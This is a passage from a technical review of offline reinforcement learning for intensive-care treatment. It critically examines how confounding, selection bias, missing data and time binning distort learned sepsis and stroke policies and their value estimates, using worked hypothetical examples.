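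They applied the method to 19,611 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III and raised a red flag when Q_D was −0.25 or lower and Q_R was 0.75 or lower. Twenty-four hours before death, more than 12% of the treatments given to patients who died had a red flag, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. The test set had 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived. If each contributed one treatment, about 34 patients who died and 16 survivors would be flagged, so roughly a third of flags would be false alarms.

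Taken literally, a red flag means that the risk of death is at least 25%, not that death is certain. Fatemi and colleagues chose the thresholds because they best separated survivors from patients who died. Such a threshold is poorly suited to harms like those in the trials. If we treat the trials' death rates as values of −Q_D, the value for the drugs in CAST is 0.083, which is too low for a flag, although the drugs more than doubled mortality. The method would flag both breath sizes in the ARDS Network trial, including the one that saved lives. It would flag only the worse arm of NICE-SUGAR, but only because the threshold falls between the two arms' death rates, 24.9% and 27.5%. Comparing treatments for the same patient would be more informative than using a fixed threshold.

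The comparison would still require records without hidden confounding, since sicker patients get higher doses. Fatemi and colleagues argue that severity does not explain their flags. They cite 77 survivors and 74 patients who died, whose SOFA scores and estimated values were similar until shortly before the first flag. But similar scores do not establish that the patients were equally ill. Fluids and vasopressors rose sharply four to eight hours before the flag, as one would expect if clinicians were responding to signs not yet reflected in the model's estimates. Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet separated treatment from outcome.

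"Unavoidable" also has a narrower meaning in the data than in the definition. Some patients died after clinicians withdrew life support or after asking to stop treatment. Before 2000, some patients with failing lungs might have appeared to be in a dead-end because clinicians had rarely tried ventilating such patients with smaller breaths.

Killian and colleagues extended this method in 2023. They estimate the whole range of outcomes after a treatment and judge the treatment by the average of the worst ones, such as the worst tenth. Their version gave warnings ten hours earlier on average and detected 20% more cases. They also add CQL's penalty, so a treatment can again look dangerous partly because clinicians rarely gave it.

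### Safe compared with what?

The best defence of staying near recorded practice is that hospitals already accept the risks of current care, so a policy that seldom departs from it cannot add much harm. This defence holds whether or not the practice is good. There are also practical reasons, and Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), for example, designed their method in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* to disturb clinicians' workflow as little as possible.

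The assumption that observed practice is safe is about *relative* safety, meaning that patients do no worse than they do now. *Absolute* safety means that the risk is acceptable in itself. A policy that copied the use of large breaths would be safe in the relative sense, even though 8.8 more patients in every 100 died with large breaths than with small ones.

The relative claim can be made precise. If a policy changes what a patient would have received with probability at most δ at each step, the chance that it changes anything over T steps is at most

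1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ

Added deaths cannot exceed this share of patients, because everyone else gets the same care as before. With δ = 1% and 18 four-hour steps, the limit is 16.5%. The real harm would usually be far smaller, since most dose changes are not fatal, but a policy that nearly matches clinicians' choices at each step has only a weak guarantee over three days.

The guarantee also requires the policy to match clinicians' decisions for individual patients, not just their recorded frequencies. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients in the same recorded state have heart failure that the data do not show, and clinicians give fluids to everyone except those 100. A policy that gives fluids to a random 90% of patients matches the clinicians' probabilities exactly. On average, it gives fluids to 90 of the patients with heart failure and withholds them from 90 of the others. This changes treatment for 18%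 of patients, although the policy's measured distance from clinicians is zero. A doctor who knows about the heart failure and overrides the advice can prevent some of this harm.

Averages can also hide harm to a group, since a policy could leave overall mortality unchanged by helping men and harming women. The records also have to describe the care patients would otherwise get today. Clinicians in the ARDS Network's hospitals substantially reduced the size of ventilator breaths after the trial. A policy trained on their records from the 1990s would match those records well, but adopting it in those hospitals now would bring back the larger breaths.

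## Confounding: how a helpful treatment comes to look harmful

In the example of large and small breaths, the better treatment looked better in the records because there was no confounding. With confounding, the worse treatment can look better, and a filter does not prevent this if both treatments are common.

### A drug that helps everyone

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with the same recorded state, half are severely ill and half are mildly ill. Clinicians can see the difference at the bedside but do not record it. A drug cuts the risk of death from 60% to 50% in the severely ill and from 20% to 10% in the mildly ill. Clinicians give it to 80% of the severely ill and 20% of the mildly ill.

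| Patients | Got the drug | Deaths | No drug | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severely ill (500) | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Mildly ill (500) | 100 | 10 (10%) | 400 | 80 (20%) |
| All, as recorded | 500 | 210 (42%) | 500 | 140 (28%) |

An algorithm can learn only from the bottom row. With +100 for a survivor and −100 for a death, the average score is 16 with the drug and 44 without it. The algorithm therefore recommends withholding the drug from everyone and predicts that 28% will die. In fact, 40% would die (300 severely ill and 100 mildly ill patients per 1,000). Under the clinicians, 35% died, and 30% would have died if everyone had received the drug. Compared with the clinicians' decisions, the learned policy appears to prevent 70 deaths per 1,000 patients but would lead to 50 more.

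The comparison is misleading because 80% of the treated patients were severely ill, compared with 20% of the untreated ones. The size of the error depends on how clinicians choose whom to treat. If they had treated half of each group, the records would show the true rates, 30% and 40%. If they had treated 62.5% of the severely ill and 37.5% of the mildly ill, both recorded rates would be 35% and the drug would look useless. If they had favored the severely ill any more than that, the drug would look harmful, so the records are most misleading when clinicians are good at spotting the sickest patients.

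The error can also make a drug look better than it is. If clinicians had given this drug to 20% of severely ill patients and 80% of mildly ill ones, the records would show 18% mortality among treated patients and 52% among untreated patients.

Adding more patients would not correct the error. With 1,000 patients, the 14-point gap has a margin of error of about 6 points, and with 100,000 the margin shrinks to 0.6, so the algorithm's estimate becomes more precise but stays wrong. Researchers cannot detect the problem from the records either, because the records would look the same if all 1,000 patients were equally ill and the drug really did raise mortality from 28% to 42%. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (2022) shows that different confounded processes can also produce identical data when there is a sequence of decisions. At best, researchers can bound the error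 by assuming a limit on how strong the hidden cause is.

### Why restricting the policy does not help

Clinicians chose each action for 500 of the 1,000 patients, so neither action is rare. SODA-RL's mask permits both. BCQ computes a ratio of 1 for both and picks the one with the higher estimate, which is no drug. Both counts are far above SPIBB's minimum, so SPIBB moves every patient to no drug. With λ = 0.1, CQL raises the estimate for the drug from 16 to 17 and lowers the estimate for no drug from 44 to 43, so it also recommends no drug.

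Withholding the drug is common in the records, yet withholding it from everyone raises mortality from 35% to 40%. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2023) treats hidden confounding as a separate problem from a shortage of data, and argues that many offline methods do not account for it.

If the charts had recorded severity, we could correct for the confounding by comparing patients within each severity group and averaging over the groups, which gives 30% mortality with the drug and 40% without. But BCQ would then compare shares within each group too. Among the mildly ill, the drug's ratio is 20/80, or 0.25, which is below the usual threshold of 0.3. BCQ would bar the drug for them and require it for the severely ill, and 35% of patients would die, the same as under the clinicians. In this case, even with the confounding removed, the filter would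 again prevent BCQ from choosing the drug for everyone.

### When treatment changes the next lab value

Treating a patient in several steps adds a further difficulty, because each treatment can change the measurement that guides the next. *Causal estimation of time-varying treatments in observational studies* gives the example of HIV care before 2016. Doctors started antiretroviral drugs only when a patient's CD4 count, a measure of immune cells, fell below a threshold. The drugs then raised the count, which affected both later treatment decisions and the patient's prospects. Epidemiologists call this *treatment-confounder feedback*.

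A sepsis example with invented numbers shows the problem. Clinicians give an early dose of a drug to half their patients, chosen without regard to how ill they are. Afterwards, lactate is high in 40% of those who got the dose and 80% of those who did not. Clinicians then give a second dose to 75% of patients with high lactate and 25% of those with low lactate. Among patients with high lactate, 50% die without the second dose and 40% die with it. Among those with low lactate, 20% die without it and 10% die with it. The early dose affects survival only by lowering lactate.

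If everyone got both doses, 40% of patients would have high lactate and 60% low, so mortality would be 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 10% = 22%. If nobody got either dose, 80% would have high lactate and 20% low, so mortality would be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 20% = 44%. The two doses together prevent 22 deaths per 100 patients.

| Analysis | Apparent reduction in deaths per 100 patients |
| --- | --- |
| Ignore lactate | 7 |
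| Compare patients with the same lactate | 10 |
| g-formula (explained below) | 22 |

Of the patients who got both doses, 30% died, compared with 37% of those who got neither. An analyst who compares these groups without accounting for lactate understates the benefit, because clinicians gave the second dose mainly to patients who were doing badly.

Analysts usually adjust for lactate by comparing patients who have the same level. This corrects the estimated effect of the second dose but hides the benefit of the first, which worked by lowering lactate, so they would conclude that the first dose does nothing.

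*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* lists this blocked effect as one of two reasons that conventional adjustment fails. The other is *collider bias*, which arises when an analyst selects patients by a variable with two causes. Suppose half the patients are frail but this is missing from their charts, and frailty raises both lactate and the risk of death. Without the early dose, lactate is high in all the frail patients and 60% of the others. With the dose, it is high in 70% of the frail and 10% of the others. Among patients with high lactate, the frail make up 87.5% of those who got the dose and 62.5% of those who did not. A comparison within the high-lactate group would therefore make the early dose look harmful, even though clinicians gave it without regard to frailty. *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality* describes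 the same problem in diabetes, where earlier treatment and an unmeasured risk factor both affect HbA1c.

A family of techniques called *g-methods* avoids both errors. *Addressing treatment switching in the ALTA-1L trial with g-methods* names three of them: the g-formula, inverse probability weighting and g-estimation. The g-formula follows the order of events. For an early treatment a₀, a later treatment a₁ and a lab value L measured between them, it is

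P(death under a₀, a₁) = Σ_l P(L = l | a₀) · P(death | a₀, L = l, a₁)

The first factor is how common each lab value is after the early treatment, and the second is the risk of death at that lab value under the later treatment. This calculation gave the 22% and 44% above. In it, the early treatment can change the lab value, whereas ordinary adjustment holds that value fixed.

Inverse probability weighting reaches the same answer by giving more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual. Among patients who got both doses, those with low lactate had only a 25% chance of the second dose, so each counts three times as much as a patient with high lactate, who had a 75% chance. After weighting, 40% of this group has high lactate, as it would if everyone got both doses, and mortality is again 22%. G-estimation instead models the effect of each treatment directly and looks for the effect size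 that leaves treatment unrelated to how patients would have fared without it.

All three methods need records of everything that affects both a treatment decision and the outcome. The hidden frailty above does not bias their estimates as long as clinicians base the second dose on lactate alone. If clinicians can also see that a patient is frail and act on it, the g-formula gives a wrong answer too.

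Q-learning already works in a similar way. It estimates the value of the second dose at each lactate level, then averages these values over the levels that follow the first dose. It therefore handles treatment-confounder feedback correctly if the state is complete, but otherwise it repeats the error from the drug example at every step.

### Recorded facts that the state leaves out

A confounder can be recorded in the charts but left out of the analysis. Riachi and colleagues argue that the Markov assumption need not be restrictive, because researchers can choose a state that summarises the patient's history. But the summary has to include whatever clinicians acted on. One built for prediction can drop a variable that adds little to the forecast but strongly affects who gets treated, and the algorithm will then attribute that variable's effect to the treatment.

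Clustering carries a similar risk. If the charts in the drug example recorded severity but clustering put both severity groups in one state, the algorithm would again learn from the overall rates of 42% and 28%.

*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) reports this kind of bias in policies learned from 21,189 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-III. Patients with and without septic shock were often grouped into the same state. Those in shock got more treatment and died more often, so the algorithm learned to recommend less treatment for everyone in that state. Liu and colleagues conclude that such policies are biased against large volumes of fluid and high doses of vasopressors.

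They addressed this by building better states. Ordinary clustering gives unimportant variables about as much weight as important ones, so they first used canonical correlation analysis to find the combinations of patient variables most closely related to the treatments given, the presence of sepsis or shock, and death. They then clustered patients on the five strongest combinations. They also added the previous 12 hours of treatment to the variables, because two patients with the same blood pressure are in very different condition if only one needs a vasopressor to maintain it.

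To check the result, they looked at the 15 states in which septic shock was most common. With ordinary clustering, clinicians had given patients in shock much higher doses of vasopressors than other patients in the same state. With the new states, the difference was much smaller. This is a good test because if clinicians treat two groups in one state differently, they must know something that the state omits. But it only works for groups that the records can tell apart. It also compares states, not policies, so it supports the explanation but doesn't measure how much the bias changed the recommendations.

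Some of the results with the new states still look suspicious. Liu and colleagues found no significant difference in estimated value between the clinicians' policy and one that never gives vasopressors and always gives the lowest level of fluids, at most 100 mL in four hours. Taken literally, this would mean that fluids and vasopressors do nothing for people with sepsis. Remaining confounding or a shortage of untreated patients in shock could explain the result. The learned policy, however, chose the largest fluid volumes for patients in shock more often than clinicians did, and chose the highest vasopressor doses less often.

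The algorithm also rated 69.9% of clinicians' actions worse than its own choice, with 99% confidence. That confidence came from retraining on random resamples of the patients, which measures the effect of chance but, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, cannot detect bias. They add that clinicians who know more than the model will probably get better outcomes even if their policy has a lower estimated value, as happened in the drug example.

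Researchers can also create a confounder by leaving treatments out of the model. Riachi and colleagues describe a policy by Cheng and colleagues for ordering blood tests. Its reward partly depended on the SOFA score, but neither the state nor the actions included the patient's treatments. Doctors may test very sick patients often, and these patients' scores may stay high whatever the tests show. The algorithm would then learn that frequent testing is bad for them.

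### Confounding through the reward

Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, examined whether a learned policy's apparent advantage could come from how sick patients were at the start. The study used data from 44,894 stroke patients in a Korean registry, all admitted after guidelines changed in April 2018. The policy chose one of six combinations of statins and drugs that prevent clots in the acute phase, and again at discharge. The main outcome was the patient's score on the modified Rankin Scale at three months, from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (dead).

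Rhee trained policies with CQL and estimated their gain over the doctors with fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which estimates a fixed policy's value by repeated regression. Reweighting patients was not an option because the learned policy differed so much from the doctors' that the effective sample size was 94 patients, or 0.21% of the total. The learner's own value estimates were unsuitable too, since across about 450 training runs they were 5 to 131 times as large as FQE's.

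The study varied the reward. The standard version gave patients a higher score for less disability, with an extra penalty for death and a small bonus for near-complete recovery. Another version added a penalty if the patient got markedly worse within 72 hours. Rhee then *residualised* these rewards by subtracting the reward a separate model predicted for each patient. This is meant to keep patients who were always likely to do badly from counting against the treatment they got.

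| Final outcome in the reward | Penalty for early worsening | Estimated gain (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw | None | +0.0069 (+0.0001 to +0.0140) |
| Raw | Raw | +0.0101 (+0.0058 to +0.0145) |
| Residualised | None | +0.0033 (−0.0011 to +0.0077) |
| Residualised | Raw | −0.0065 (−0.0111 to −0.0019) |
| Residualised | Residualised | +0.0025 (−0.0024 to +0.0075) |

The gain of +0.0101 had a p-value of 0.0002, which many readers would take as strong evidence. With both parts of the reward residualised, the gain fell to +0.0025, with a p-value of 0.291. Even the larger gain was only about 6% of the smallest difference that matters to patients, which Rhee takes to be one point on the Rankin scale.

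To find out which part of the reward was responsible, Rhee used a *factorial design*, which tests different combinations of raw and residualised parts. Residualising only the final outcome took the gain from +0.0101 to −0.0065. Rhee reports this as 218.6% of the overall fall from +0.0101 to +0.0025. The share exceeds 100% because residualising the rest of the reward as well partly reversed the initial drop.

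The overshoot casts some doubt on Rhee's interpretation, because if residualising only removed a bias, it should not make the policy look reliably worse than the doctors, as it did in that row. The paper also reports no result for a raw outcome with a residualised penalty, although the design it describes requires one. Its average effect for residualising the outcome, −0.0101, matches the figure calculated from the rows with no penalty and the rows with a raw penalty, so those may be the rows it actually compared.

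### What subtracting the prognosis does

The drug example helps explain the result. Suppose the charts record severity but the state omits it. Overall, 52% of severely ill patients and 18% of mildly ill patients died. Given each group's mix of severity, we would expect 45.2% of treated patients to die, and 42% did. We would expect 24.8% of untreated patients to die, and 28% did. Once we subtract each group's expected death rate from its actual rate, the drug appears to prevent 6.4 deaths per 100 patients instead of causing 14.

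The sign is now right, but the estimate falls short of the true benefit of 10 because the 52% and 18% already include the drug's effect on the patients who got it. Rhee estimates that residualising removes at most 27% of the true effect in the stroke data. Correcting for this raises the gain with a residualised outcome from +0.0033 to only about +0.0045.

If the state had included severity, subtracting the prognosis would have changed the value of every policy by the same amount, leaving the gap between any two policies unchanged. The fall in the stroke study therefore suggests that the original analysis had not fully adjusted for how ill patients were. One likely reason is that the prognosis model used 743 variables and the state only 421.

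Rhee calls the problem *reward-embedded confounding* and presents it as a separate pathway, but it looks more like ordinary confounding by recorded severity that the state or the neural network failed to capture. A simpler analysis in the same paper fits this reading. It modelled the outcome separately for patients with and without statins, and residualising cut the apparent benefit by 75%. Those models already included 719 of the 743 variables, so residualising would have changed little if they had adjusted fully.

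Two details weaken the three-month comparison. First, the residualised outcome also dropped the extra penalty for death and the bonus for recovery, so the subtraction was not the only change. Second, the appendix describes the 743 variables as available at admission, but it mentions removing discharge disability scores and length of stay only from the state. If those measures remained among the 743 variables, the subtraction also removed some of the early treatment's effect.

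The one-year results avoid the first of these problems. Both versions used plain disability scores for 35,744 patients, but one subtracted the average score and the other subtracted each patient's predicted score. The gain fell from +0.0133 with the average score to −0.0004 with the predicted scores.

### Why a high E-value gave no protection

Rhee also calculated an *E-value*, a common check for hidden confounding. It is the smallest risk ratio that a hidden cause would need to have with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away a result. Residualising with recorded variables removed most of the gain of +0.0101, even though its E-value of 18.37 suggested that only an implausibly strong hidden cause could account for it.

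Rhee explains that E-values concern causes missing from the records, whereas severity was recorded. E-values are meant for analyses that have already adjusted for the recorded causes, and this one had not fully done so.

The calculation is also doubtful. The E-value formula is E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)), where RR is a risk ratio. The study had no risk ratio, so Rhee used exp(gain / standard error), which measures the estimate's precision rather than its size. The standard error came from 15 evaluations, which Rhee cautiously counted as three independent ones. Counting all 15 as independent raises the E-value from 18.37 to 302 without adding any information about confounding.

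VanderWeele and Ding, who introduced the E-value in 2017, suggest a different conversion for continuous outcomes, based on the effect relative to the spread between patients. A rough calculation using their method gives an E-value of about 1.2 here, so even a weak hidden cause could explain the gain.

The study has broader limits. Its single author works for a medical AI company, and the data come from one registry of large Korean hospitals that follow guidelines closely, which leaves a policy little room to improve on the doctors. About 98% of the state variables were the same at both decisions, so the study provides little evidence about feedback over many steps. Residualising cannot remove the effect of anything the registry did not record, and Rhee describes the method as a stress test, not a causal remedy. The study is good evidence that an apparently significant gain can depend on how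 researchers write the reward, but weaker evidence about exactly why.

### What current clinical papers concede

Clinical papers now often acknowledge the problem. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* notes that reinforcement learning models assume no unmeasured confounding, "which is rarely true". It cites the clinician's overall impression of a patient as something the records lack, and advises treating most recommendations as hypotheses.

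In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used CQL, a conservative method, to learn when to give steroids to patients with sepsis, with data from 3,070 patients in MIMIC-IV and 372 in a second database. They too concede that CQL, though it reduces the overestimation of rarely used actions, cannot remove residual confounding or the bias from how doctors choose whom to treat. They say their state representation may miss infection control, choice of antibiotics and clinicians' judgement, among other things.

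Zhang and colleagues' policy gave steroids to fewer patients than the doctors did. On the first day in the second database, it treated 21.5% of patients, while the doctors treated 46.5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the policy may start steroids only when there are clearer signs that a patient needs them. Confounding would produce the same pattern, since doctors usually reserve steroids for patients whose shock persists despite vasopressors, and these patients die more often. The 17 variables in the state include the vasopressor dose only indirectly, as part of the total SOFA score. A patient on a high dose can have the same total as one with failing kidneys and normal blood pressure.

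The policy's estimated value was 1.94, compared with 1.84 for the doctors, but neither figure is believable. The reward was +1 for survival and −1 for death, plus up to 0.15 a day for improvement, for at most seven days. Since 38.6% of patients died, the doctors' policy should average about 0.23 from the rewards for survival and death, and at most about 1.3 in total even if every patient earned the full bonus every day.

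## Who and what the records leave out

If clinicians treated patients at random, there would be no confounding, but their records could still mislead. Hospitals and researchers decide which patients, and which hours of their illness, to include in the data. If that choice depends on both treatment and prognosis, it creates a false association, called *selection bias*.

### Getting into the data

An intensive care database contains only the patients whom doctors admitted to intensive care. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with an infection, half of them severely ill. Doctors give 500 of the 1,000 a drug without regard to severity, and the drug does nothing. Of the severely ill, 40% die, compared with 10% of the mildly ill. The hospital moves everyone on the drug to intensive care because the drug needs close monitoring, and it moves the severely ill there whether or not they get the drug.

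| Patients | In the whole hospital | Deaths | In intensive care | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Got the drug | 500 | 125 (25%) | 500 | 125 (25%) |
| No drug | 500 | 125 (25%) | 250 | 100 (40%) |

In the intensive care data, the drug seems to prevent 15 deaths per 100 patients. The comparison leaves out 250 mildly ill patients who did not get the drug and stayed on an ordinary ward, where most of them recovered. This is collider bias, as in the example of frailty and lactate, except that here the admission rule selected the patients before any researcher saw the data. If the charts recorded severity, researchers could compare the severely ill with each other and find 40% mortality with or without the drug. They could not make this comparison for the mildly ill, because all of those in intensive care got the drug.

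Researchers select patients again when they define the disease. Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code and ended up with 20,090 admissions. To count as having sepsis, an adult needed a SOFA score of at least 2, a prescription for antibiotics and laboratory work for signs of infection. The last two are clinicians' decisions, so the data leave out patients whose infections nobody suspected.

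This too can create a false association. Suppose doctors test every infected patient who has a fever, but test those without a fever only if they look very ill. A quarter of each group are very ill, and 40% of the very ill die, compared with 10% of the others. Among tested patients, 17.5% of those with a fever die, compared with 40% of those without. Fever has no effect on survival in this example, but an algorithm trained on the tested patients' records would rate patients with a fever as safer and could learn to avoid treatments that reduce fever.

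The definition of sepsis can also change between databases. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (Liang, Pan and Xiong, 2026) required antibiotics and a body fluid culture in MIMIC-IV. For eICU, a database from many American hospitals, it used the diagnosis codes that staff entered at admission. A policy may do worse in one database than in the other because "sepsis" covers different patients in each.

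### Leaving the data

Patients leave the records when they die, go home or move elsewhere, and all three depend on their condition. The AI Clinician learned from deaths within 90 days, but its developers tested it in other hospitals on survival to discharge. The two outcomes can differ. Suppose 20% of patients die within 90 days, with or without vasopressors. The hospital sends half of the dying patients who are not on vasopressors to a hospice, but keeps all those who are, because moving them would be unsafe. Hospital mortality is then 20% with vasopressors and 10% without, so vasopressors appear to double the risk of death.

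Decisions to withdraw life support are harder to handle. Ren and Liao warned that a model may learn to copy them if they stay in the data. According to Ji and colleagues, the AI Clinician's code is meant to prevent this by removing patients who received vasopressors, were off them by the end of the record, and died within 24 hours of that time.

But this filter selects patients by their outcome. Suppose 100 patients come off vasopressors near the end of their records. Eighty recover, ten die after their families agree to stop treatment, and ten die because clinicians stopped the drug too early. The filter removes all 20 deaths, so stopping the drug looks perfectly safe. If researchers could find the orders for comfort care in the charts, they could remove the first ten deaths and keep the other ten.

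### Deaths before treatment could start

Suppose 100 patients arrive with the same illness, and 20 die before they can start a certain drug. Of the other 80, half, chosen at random, get the drug. The drug has no effect, and 25% of each half die.

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Mortality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Got the drug | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| Could have got it but did not | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| Died before it could start | 20 | 20 | 100% |
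| All who never got the drug | 60 | 30 | 50% |

An analyst who compares the first row with the last will conclude that the drug halves mortality. Epidemiologists call this error *immortal time bias*, because nobody in the treated group could have died before treatment began. The remedy is to start follow-up for both groups at the same moment, when the drug becomes available. The comparison is then between the first two rows, and the apparent effect disappears.

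The same problem can recur within a four-hour step, even though Q-learning should prevent it by comparing patients who are alive at the start of each step. If the 20 early deaths and the decisions about the drug all fell within the same four hours, the data would code the 20 as "no drug", and the algorithm would compare 25% with 50%. Recorded fluid volumes create a similar bias. A patient who dies one hour into a step has received a quarter of what the same drip would have delivered in four hours, so small volumes look more dangerous than they are.

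The AI Clinician's records also include a period in which no patient can die. The records start up to 28 hours before the onset of sepsis, according to the code that Ji and colleagues used, and a patient has an onset only if they live long enough for clinicians to suspect an infection. If a treatment killed some patients before clinicians suspected an infection, those patients would never enter the data, and the treatment would look harmless in the hours before onset.

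### Tests that nobody ordered

Clinicians often order a lactate test because they are worried about a patient's circulation, so the order itself is informative, whatever the result. The absence of an order is informative too, which statisticians call *informative missingness*. In MIMIC-IV, Liang and colleagues found that patients whom staff monitored more intensively were more likely to die in hospital, presumably because staff watch sicker patients more closely.

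The time at which a nurse writes a note can also be informative about the patient, apart from the note's content. In MIMIC-III, nurses wrote only 31.6% of their notes at night, but 24.6% of the night notes described a sudden change in the patient's condition, compared with 8.3% of the day notes.

Most algorithms need a number for every variable at every step, so researchers fill in the missing values, a practice called *imputation*. Suppose clinicians measure lactate in the 300 sickest-looking patients out of 1,000, and the average result is 4 mmol/L, well above normal. Filling the gaps with that average gives the other 700 a high lactate that most of them probably did not have. Carrying each patient's last result forward is usually better, but it makes yesterday's normal result look like today's. Either way, the filled-in data no longer show which patients worried clinicians enough to be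 tested. Because clinicians treat those patients differently, imputation can hide a source of confounding by severity that the charts had recorded.

Liang and colleagues kept the information instead. For each of 16 vital signs and laboratory values, their model uses the latest result, the time since staff measured it, the number of measurements so far, the share of hours without one, and how often staff measured it in the past six hours. Results count for less as they age. The model also uses the text, recency and frequency of clinical notes. A neural network combines all this into a patient state. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which avoids estimating the value of actions that clinicians did not take, then learns a policy for choosing among nine combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses.

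The team estimated the policy's value with fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), using a reward of +1 for survival and −1 for death in hospital. Only the two MIMIC databases included notes.

| Database | Intensive care stays | Clinicians | Learned policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIMIC-III | 15,415 | 0.528 | 0.679 |
| MIMIC-IV | 32,837 | 0.521 | 0.634 |
| eICU | 24,562 | 0.534 | 0.604 |

Removing the information about measurement patterns from the MIMIC-III model lowered its value from 0.679 to 0.548, so most of the apparent gain over clinicians depended on that information. The model also predicted later deaths in hospital less accurately without it. This is more convincing evidence because researchers can check those predictions against what happened.

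The value estimates are doubtful. In MIMIC-III, 13.2% of the patients died, so the clinicians' average reward should have been about 0.74. Discounting by 0.99 per step over a typical 12-step stay lowers this to about 0.66. FQE gave the clinicians 0.528, an underestimate of about 0.13, which is nearly as large as the claimed gain of 0.15. The gain is real if FQE underestimates both policies equally, but that is an assumption.

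Liang and colleagues also counted how often each policy broke rules based on sepsis guidelines, for example by giving high doses of vasopressors before the patient had received enough fluid. They trained some versions with a penalty for breaking these rules.

| Policy (MIMIC-III) | Estimated value | Guideline violations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinicians | 0.528 | 7.9% |
| Vital signs and laboratory values only | 0.591 | 18.2% |
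| Full model | 0.679 | 13.1% |
| Vital signs and laboratory values only, with penalty | 0.582 | 7.8% |
| Full model, with penalty | 0.662 | 5.3% |

Without the penalty, the full model broke the rules much more often than clinicians did. IQL learns by imitating clinicians' recorded actions, giving more weight to those that seem to have turned out well, but staying close to practice in this way did not keep the policy within the guidelines. The penalty fixed this and reduced the estimated value only slightly. But the researchers scored the policy on the same rules they had penalised it for breaking, so the 5.3% is not evidence that it avoids other hazards.

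A policy that relies on test orders also relies on clinicians' habits. If a hospital began measuring lactate in every patient each morning, the model might classify healthy patients as worrying. Some evidence suggests that habits matter. When the model was trained on MIMIC-III and applied unchanged to eICU, it scored 0.562, and its gain over clinicians was only 40% of the gain it achieved when trained on eICU.

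### Events inside a time step

Researchers also call the equal time steps in a patient's record *bins*. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is normal all morning, collapses at 1 p.m. and recovers after a clinician starts a vasopressor at 1:15. With four-hour bins, the collapse, the treatment and the recovery all fall in the noon-to-4 p.m. bin, and the data no longer show their order.

When a patient's blood pressure collapses and then recovers on a vasopressor between noon and 4 p.m., both common ways to line up states and actions go wrong. If the state is the average blood pressure over those four hours, it includes the recovery, so the algorithm bases the decision on something that happened after it. If the state comes from the previous bin, the clinician appears to have given a vasopressor to someone with normal blood pressure, and the collapse shows up in the next state as though the drug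 had caused it.

This second error is very common. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) looked at insulin infusions in 12,238 intensive care patients from MIMIC-IV. They found 39,342 cases in which a clinician increased the insulin after a high glucose reading, typically 14 minutes later, and 2,049 in which a clinician reduced or stopped it after a low one, typically eight minutes later. Even with one-hour bins, more than 70% of these readings fell into the same bin as the insulin change, so the reading seemed to follow the decision it had prompted.

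If bins start at arbitrary times, two events 14 minutes apart have a 46 in 60 chance (77%) of landing in the same one-hour bin. With four-hour bins, the chance is 94%. Averaging also hides events, since a dangerously low reading of 3 mmol/L and a high one of 11 average to 7, which is normal.

To test whether this harms the learned policies, Frost and colleagues simulated 30 patients with type 1 diabetes, using 18 for training, six for tuning and six for the final test. American regulators accept the simulator in place of animal studies. In place of a clinician, a reasonably good but imperfect algorithm adjusted each patient's insulin at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours, producing 10 million recorded time steps.

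The researchers made four versions of the data. One kept the real decision times, and another treated every ten minutes as a new decision, even when the dose had simply continued. The other two used two-hour and four-hour bins. On each version, they trained IQL, conservative Q-learning (CQL) and plain imitation of the simulated clinician 50 times each, then used the resulting policies to treat the six test patients.

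IQL and CQL did clearly better than the simulated clinician when they learned from the real decision times. Results got progressively worse with the ten-minute version, two-hour bins and four-hour bins. Every policy trained on four-hour bins did worse than the simulated clinician, and some scored up to 60% lower than policies trained on the unaltered data.

FQE learned from the same distorted records, so it did not reveal the damage. On binned data it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the policies achieved, while its predictions on the unaltered data were fairly accurate. A research team that used binned data throughout could therefore take a harmful policy into a clinical trial because its estimated returns looked good.

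The size of the effect may differ in sepsis. The simulated clinician made a decision every 65 minutes on average, so each four-hour bin combined three or four decisions. The intervals were also random, whereas real clinicians act sooner when a patient gets worse. The policies trained on four-hour bins never treated patients at four-hour intervals, so part of their poor performance may come from the change in timing. The ten-minute version supports this explanation, since it kept events in order and still produced worse policies than the unaltered data.

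The problem still matters because binning is the norm. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies and found that 43 had resampled their data into regular intervals. They recommend keeping the real decision times and using a *semi-Markov* model, which accounts for the length of each interval. If a treatment continues for a time Δt before the next decision, the algorithm discounts the value of the next state by γ^Δt instead of γ.

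Shorter bins are a simpler option, though the evidence for them in sepsis is mixed. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours with otherwise identical methods. The results depended on the learning set-up, but one-hour and two-hour steps gave the best and most stable policies. Liang and colleagues got their highest FQE score with four-hour steps (0.679, compared with 0.661 for one-hour steps), but in the diabetes trial FQE was least reliable when the bins were wide.

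### Reading the predicted courses

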